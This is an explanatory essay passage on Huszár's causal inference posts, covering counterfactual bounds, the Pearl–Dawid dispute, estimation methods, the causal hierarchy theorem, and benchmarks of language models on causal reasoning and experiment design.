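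Beckers also traces the disagreement to hidden factors. Pearl assumes that these factors would fully determine each outcome if we knew them, while Dawid sees no reason to believe that factors that do this always exist. Beckers proposes a compromise for models that include every real cause, so that only chance remains. In these models, he treats the outcomes under different values of the causes as independent. For the run of script 1, the answer would then be the whole bell curve around 4, the same as for the intervention, instead of 5.40 or 2.60. In scripts 2 and 3 the causes of y don't change, so y keeps its actual value of 3.01. The proposal gives definite answers, but Beckers admits that it is hard to know in practice whether a model includes every cause.

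### What experiments can still rule out

Experiments can measure some counterfactuals directly. Researchers could ask patients which treatment they want, then assign one at random. The results for patients who wanted the drug but didn't get it would show how people who would have chosen the drug do without it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution "realizable" if physical experiments can produce samples from it. Counterfactuals about the same person's outcomes both with and without a treatment are not realizable. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of the share of people for whom physical activity makes the difference between having diabetes and not, which no trial can measure.

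Experiments can still put bounds on such a share. In the example with severe and mild cases, 70% of patients would recover if everyone were treated and 50% if nobody were. Some patients recover only if treated, and some may recover only if untreated because the treatment harms them. The first share must exceed the second by 20 points, so at least 20% of patients recover only if treated. At most 50% do, because only 50% fail to recover without treatment.

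More information can narrow this range. *Personalized decision making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023) combines trial data with records of what happens when people choose for themselves whether to be treated. Anyone who recovers only if treated must appear in the hospital's records either as a treated patient who recovered (29% of the total) or as an untreated patient who didn't (19%), so the upper limit falls to 48%. Knowing the severity of each case lowers the limit more, to an average of 40%. The limit is 50% for severe cases and 30% for mild ones, because only 30% of mild cases fail to recover without treatment. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2022) studies how causal diagrams can tighten such bounds in general.

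| Information used | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 20 points only | 20–60% | 0–40% |
| Both recovery rates, 70% and 50% | 20–50% | 0–30% |
| Both rates and the hospital's overall records | 20–48% | 0–28% |
| Recovery rates for each level of severity | 20–40% | 0–20% |
| Both rates, assuming the treatment harms nobody | 20% | 0% |

The first row matters because medical trials often report only the difference, as Mueller and Pearl (2023) point out in *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*. If severity and treatment were the only causes and everything else were chance, Beckers's method would give 31% and 11%.

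The assumption in the last row is partly testable. If a treatment harms nobody, the recovery rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rates with nobody treated and with everybody treated. The hospital's 60% lies between 50% and 70%, so its records are consistent with no harm but don't prove it.

### Do the bounds help anyone decide?

Mueller and Pearl's main example shows how much we can learn from the extra records. In their invented trial, 49% of men survive with a drug and 21% without it. When men choose for themselves, 70% take the drug, and 70% survive both among those who take it and among those who don't.

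Men who take the drug by choice and survive are therefore 49% of all men. The survival rate in the trial's drug group is also 49%, so the men who avoid the drug would all have died if they had taken it. Since 70% of these men survive without it, the drug would kill 21% of all men. By the same reasoning, the trial's untreated group shows that the men who choose the drug would all have died without it, so it saves 49% of all men. Women have almost the same trial results, but their records imply that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none.

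These conclusions require that the trial and the records cover the same kind of people, and that the drug works the same way whether people choose it or are assigned it. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think this is very unlikely in practice. They cite a study of arthritis drugs in which two parts had nearly identical designs but importantly different patients.

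Dawid and Senn also object to how Mueller and Pearl would use the results. Mueller and Pearl say a man should hesitate before taking a drug with a 21% chance of killing him. Dawid and Senn reply that 49% of men survive if all of them take it and only 21% if none do. A doctor who gave each harm three times the weight of each benefit would withhold the drug, because 3 × 21 is more than 49. As a result, 28 more men in every 100 would die. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's approach to personalized medicine "utterly meaningless". He also says that counterfactual fairness, the subject of Huszár's question about Alice, could be dangerous.

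Dawid and Senn are right if the aim is to save as many lives as possible. A man who knows only the trial results and his own sex has a better chance with the drug, even though it would kill some men like him. Mueller and Pearl's advice makes sense only for somebody who thinks a death caused by the drug is worse than a death from the disease. The records do show that letting the men choose is a better policy, since 70% then survive, but we can find that policy by comparing 70% with 49%, without using a counterfactual.

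Questions of blame are different, because they concern a choice that somebody has already made. Suppose a man in the trial took the drug and died. In the drug group 51% of men died, including the 21% of all men who would have lived without the drug, so the probability that the drug killed him is 21/51, or about 41%. For a man who chose the drug himself and died, the probability is 0, because all the men who chose it would have died without it. The trial's survival rates alone can't give either figure.

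## How were the posts received, and does their argument still hold?

Huszár's first post found readers quickly. Within days, a blogger reprinted its opening in *Addressing Causation vs Curve Fitting* and described the rest as "thoughtful but very technical". In the fast.ai thread *Controversy*, an economist listed it with an essay by Michael Nielsen, who wrote a popular online guide to neural networks, as the best articles they had found on Pearl's work and deep learning. A commenter on a review of Pearl's book recommended it as a nice introduction.

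The economist still doubted that better prediction could overcome hidden common causes. Another person in the thread, who was partway through *The Book of Why*, came close to Huszár's position. They found Pearl's point exhilarating, but saw no reason to stop training deep networks and only draw causal diagrams.

Readers' study notes show where the posts are hard to follow. In *Intro to causal inference by Ferenc*, one reader wrote out p(y|do(x)) as a ratio and wondered whether the denominator, the probability of x after the intervention, should simply be 1. It is 1, because setting x puts all the probability on the chosen value. Another reader, who took notes in Korean, couldn't fully follow how removing arrows works in the first post, because it gave no example, and didn't understand what do-calculus does. Huszár's three scripts provide an example of removing arrows, but he never wrote an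 explanation of do-calculus.

Researchers have used the series too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) cites the first post alongside textbooks. Reizinger, who co-wrote the fourth post, later wrote a longer, more formal series of his own. In *Pearls of Causality #10*, he includes a result that would have helped Huszár's readers, which is that if the noise terms are independent, the effect of x on y is identifiable whenever the data include x, y and all the direct causes of x. These scattered examples don't show how many people learned causal inference from the posts.

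### What a learner has to find elsewhere

Huszár explains how to decide which quantity to estimate but leaves the estimation to "deep learning, SGD, variational bounds, etc." Anyone analysing real data therefore needs other material.

Inverse probability weighting, a common estimation method, counts a case more heavily the less likely it was to get the treatment it got. In the hospital example, doctors treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients and each treated mild patient as 1/0.2 = 5. The 200 severe and 90 mild patients who recovered after treatment count as 250 + 450 = 700 out of a weighted total of 1,000, the same 70% that the adjustment formula gave. When there are many variables, a network can learn the treatment probabilities. But 100 treated mild patients now stand in for 500, so a few lucky recoveries among them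 could shift the answer noticeably.

Huszár also leaves out instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose nobody recorded severity, but doctors treat 70% of patients when a certain specialist is on duty and 30% otherwise. If 64% of patients recover on the specialist's days and 56% on other days, then 40 extra treatments per 100 patients produced 8 extra recoveries, so each extra treatment raised the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points on average. This figure can't be derived from the three rules of do-calculus alone, because it needs an assumption that no diagram contains, such as that the treatment helps severe and mild cases by the same amount. Economists routinely estimate effects like this one, although they are non-identifiable by Huszár's definition.

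Third, the posts omit the language of potential outcomes, which many statisticians and economists use instead of diagrams. In this framework, each patient has two outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and we can see only one of them. In an interview in *Causal Inference*, Pearl (2022) credits the computer scientist Joseph Halpern with showing that this framework and structural equations are logically equivalent. Someone who knows only the posts is therefore missing only a notation, but they will need it to read much of the applied literature.

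Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University, has since written lecture notes for graduate students who know basic machine learning but have never studied causality, almost the same audience as Huszár's. The notes, *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024), draw on potential outcomes and do-calculus, and cover weighting, matching, instrumental variables and randomized trials. Cho then uses causal diagrams to explain why predictors fail when conditions change.

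Huszár's scripts are still the better first example. Cho introduces the same ambiguity with two models. He says they give an output the same distribution for any given input, but as printed, one of them adds the input twice. Even with that error corrected, the input causes the output in both models, so setting the input gives the same answer as observing it.

### What passive data can't settle

Huszár's central claim is that no amount of observational data can replace a causal diagram. In *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, he compares these diagrams with the priors of Bayesian statistics, which are the beliefs an analyst starts from. He calls priors nice to have, because they let the analyst manage with less data, but considers causal diagrams "a must-have".

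Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost any structural equation model, there is another that gives all the same observational probabilities but a different result for some intervention. There is also one that gives the same results for every intervention but a different answer to some counterfactual. "Almost any" means that if you drew a model's probabilities at random from a continuous range, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* proves a related theorem with a different definition of "almost any" and concludes that no statistical test can verify assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions.

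The hospital's records without severity allowed any effect between −52 and +48 percentage points, so without further assumptions they can't even show whether the treatment helps or harms. The upper limit is the share of patients who were treated and recovered plus the share who were untreated and didn't recover. The lower limit is minus the share of all other patients. The two shares always add up to 100%, so passive data on any yes-or-no treatment and outcome give a range that is 100 points wide and includes zero.

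None of this implies that a machine trained to predict can't reason about causes. Pearl (2018) makes that further claim in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, arguing that the hierarchy prevents systems "based only on associations" from reasoning about new actions, experiments and explanations. In a footnote, he adds that a cleverer training objective wouldn't help as long as the system makes no reference to "the world outside the data".

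Whether Pearl's condition applies to language models depends on what counts as their data. A table of air pressures and barometer readings doesn't show which causes which. But a language model trained to predict text also learns from sentences saying that moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, and from many reports of experiments, instructions and explanations. A model could use this knowledge to answer many causal questions without violating the theorem, because other people did the experiments. Huszár's argument in the 2018 post still holds, since he wrote only that the causal assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observations being analysed.

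### Pearl and Gelman on where assumptions come from

Huszár and Pearl agree on estimation. Six months after the interview that prompted the series, Pearl wrote in *The Seven Tools* that estimating the final formula from limited data is "where deep learning techniques excel". In his 2019 interview, he repeated that machine learning excels at this step, but called it "almost helpless" at working out the formula. Huszár proposed the same division of labour.

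Their tone is very different. Huszár writes as a convert, while Pearl writes as somebody whose field is still ignoring him. In his essay *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020), Pearl attacks the view that all knowledge comes from data, so that a simple network could eventually reach Einstein's level by interacting with its surroundings. He gives three reasons for building in models made by people:

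- Evolution is slow. In the COVID-19 pandemic, people had to act on sparse, unreliable data, and relied on existing models of how epidemics spread.
- Knowledge has to be stored in some form, and a store of conditional probabilities can't be used to predict the effects of actions.
- People think in terms of cause and effect, so a machine has to present its conclusions to them in those terms.

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, replied that babies and chimpanzees learn about causes before anybody can give them a theory. He suggested that a machine could do the same from observations that include the results of its own or other agents' interventions. Pearl answered that a baby starts with a richer inborn "template" than a chimpanzee, and that causal modelling describes such a template. Bengio agreed, and said he would call the template an inductive bias, the machine learning term for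 whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations to others. By the end they disagreed about very little, since Pearl had accepted that a machine might discover the contents of a causal model on its own, and Bengio had accepted that it needs some built-in structure to do so.

Andrew Gelman objects to Pearl's tools. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, he writes that he doesn't think the do operator "makes sense as a general construct", and that Pearl seems to complicate statistical problems by adding causal structure. In the comments he also doubts causal discovery, because in the problems he has worked on "everything is connected to everything else", leaving no missing arrows to find. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to learn a causal diagram from social data.

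But Gelman agrees that statisticians spend too little time on where their assumptions come from, and says that causal inference requires causal identification. This is the point that matters most for Huszár, because even a researcher who rejects the do operator needs the assumptions Huszár was writing about.

### What good predictions reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), two researchers at Google DeepMind, have proved a result that connects prediction to causal knowledge more closely than Pearl's remarks suggest. Their paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considers an agent that has to keep making good decisions after somebody interferes with the process that generates its data.

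Suppose an agent sees x = 3 from one of Huszár's scripts and has to guess y. Normally the best guess is 4 for every script. Now suppose somebody adds 2 to either x or y as the script computes it, and tells the agent about the change.

| Script | Best guess with no change | After adding 2 to x | After adding 2 to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (x causes y) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 (y causes x) | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
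| 3 (z causes both) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

In script 1, y depends on the new x, so the rule y = x + 1 still works. In scripts 2 and 3, the addition comes too late to affect y, so the agent should subtract 2 from x before applying the rule. Adding 2 to y distinguishes script 2 from script 3, because the addition affects x only in script 2. Each row is different, so anyone who saw an agent guess correctly in all these situations could work out which script it was dealing with.

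Richens and Everitt prove this in general. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer can reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities from an agent's optimal choices under a large enough set of such changes. If the choices are only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model, and when the loss from those choices is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out the optimal choices.

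The result assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect its surroundings, which is true of prediction but not of playing a game. It also assumes that the agent can cope with changes to all the relevant variables, including ones it can't see. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that an agent concerned only with its next step can behave optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

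These theorems support Pearl's view that robust behaviour requires causal knowledge, but undermine the idea that learned systems can't have it. They don't show that a particular system is robust enough for the theorems to apply, or how it acquired the knowledge.

### Data from several environments

Since finishing the series, Huszár has studied data gathered under different conditions as a possible source of causal knowledge. In the first post he assumed independent, identically distributed data, meaning that every case is drawn separately from the same joint distribution. In *Causal de Finetti* (2022) and a later paper on estimating effects, he and his co-authors work instead with exchangeable data, in which the order of the cases carries no information. For example, each hospital might have its own unknown mix of patients, so cases from the same hospital resemble one another.

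Comparing data from several places can favour one causal direction, although data from a single place fit both equally well. Suppose script 1 runs in two places, and x averages 0 in the first and 2 in the second. In both places y averages x + 1 for a given x, so only the distribution of x differs. Someone who believed that y causes x would have to explain two changes, because the average of y rises from 1 to 3 and the average of x for a given y rises from (y − 1)/4 to (y − 1)/4 + 1.5. If separate mechanisms vary independently, it would be a strange coincidence if the two always changed together.

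The comparison still needs assumptions, because a hidden common cause can mislead us in many environments as easily as in one. If script 3 ran in the two places with z averaging 0 and 2, its output would again look exactly like script 1's, even though x has no effect on y.

*Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Huszár supervised jointly with Bernhard Schölkopf, studies how to estimate the effects of interventions from such data. It assumes independent causal mechanisms and points out that the usual frameworks, including do-calculus, typically apply only to identically distributed samples. Huszár's later research therefore relaxes an assumption of the first post but keeps its argument, because the extra information comes from changes in the conditions.

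### Can language models reason about what didn't happen?

Researchers have tested language models on counterfactuals in two ways. One is to specify a formal model, so that each question has a single right answer. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), language models did little better than chance on CounterBench, a 2025 benchmark of this kind.

The other approach is to ask open questions about the real world, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 of these questions to six models in *The Illusion of What If*. Nobody knows the right answers, so the researchers graded the explanations. Half of the score is the share of causal links that the answer states clearly and consistently, and the other half comes from criteria written for each question, such as staying faithful to the premise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at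 64.62%, and the lowest score was 51.99%.

Huszár had doubted that there could be a general benchmark for counterfactuals. This one avoids the problem by measuring how well a model argues, so a coherent but wrong answer could score highly. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, did all the grading, so the small gaps between models may partly reflect its biases. Neither test is strong evidence about whether models can work out causes that nobody has written down.

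### Models that run their own experiments

For that, a model needs to be able to act. If the hospital assigned treatment by coin toss, half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones would get it. About 70% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones would recover, and ordinary curve fitting would find the 20-point effect without any record of severity. The coin toss stops severity from influencing treatment, which Huszár represents by deleting the arrow between them when he mutilates a diagram.

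Reinforcement learners may be able to sidestep causal questions, as Huszár remarks, if they choose their own actions and know why they chose them. Acting is not enough by itself. The doctors in the original example also acted, but their records were misleading because their choices depended on severity. A program that learns from other people's decisions has the same problem unless it knows what those decisions were based on.

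*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use this advantage. In its repair task, the output of an imaginary system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has fallen. The model can change any of about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find a fix. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowledge from text is an unreliable guide. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix the researchers found in their own search.

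OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with a working fix in 53% of cases. It also explained the causes correctly in 43%. The percentages of working fixes below are for four of the nine kinds of problem.

| What makes the problem hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported output but not the real one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56 | 39 | 38 |
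| Two separate causes each need a fix | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The second row directly tests the difference between seeing and doing. A system that relied only on associations would move the control the wrong way, but GPT-6 Astra found a working fix more than half the time. The last two rows show a different kind of failure. When there were two causes, the models rarely recommended fixes for both, and the group problems needed both a rule for whom to treat and a fix for another cause.

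A simple program did nearly as well as the best model. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, tested the most promising ones, and found a working fix in 51% of cases. Correlations are useful for deciding what to try, as long as an experiment follows. But the program was poor at explaining the causes and never solved the problems in the last two rows.

Chen and colleagues also gave models a set of tasks that state the causal question or decision in advance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90% of the main tasks right, but it almost never managed a repair. Huszár wanted researchers to use causal inference to decide what to estimate, which still seems to be the harder part for some models. The models were normally given only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra was given its full history, the share of cases it both fixed and explained rose from 41%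 to 56%.

In AI research, a model can already choose experiments better than experts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results. A hospital that has to wait five years to learn whether a treatment worked can't experiment that way, and would still need the causal diagram.
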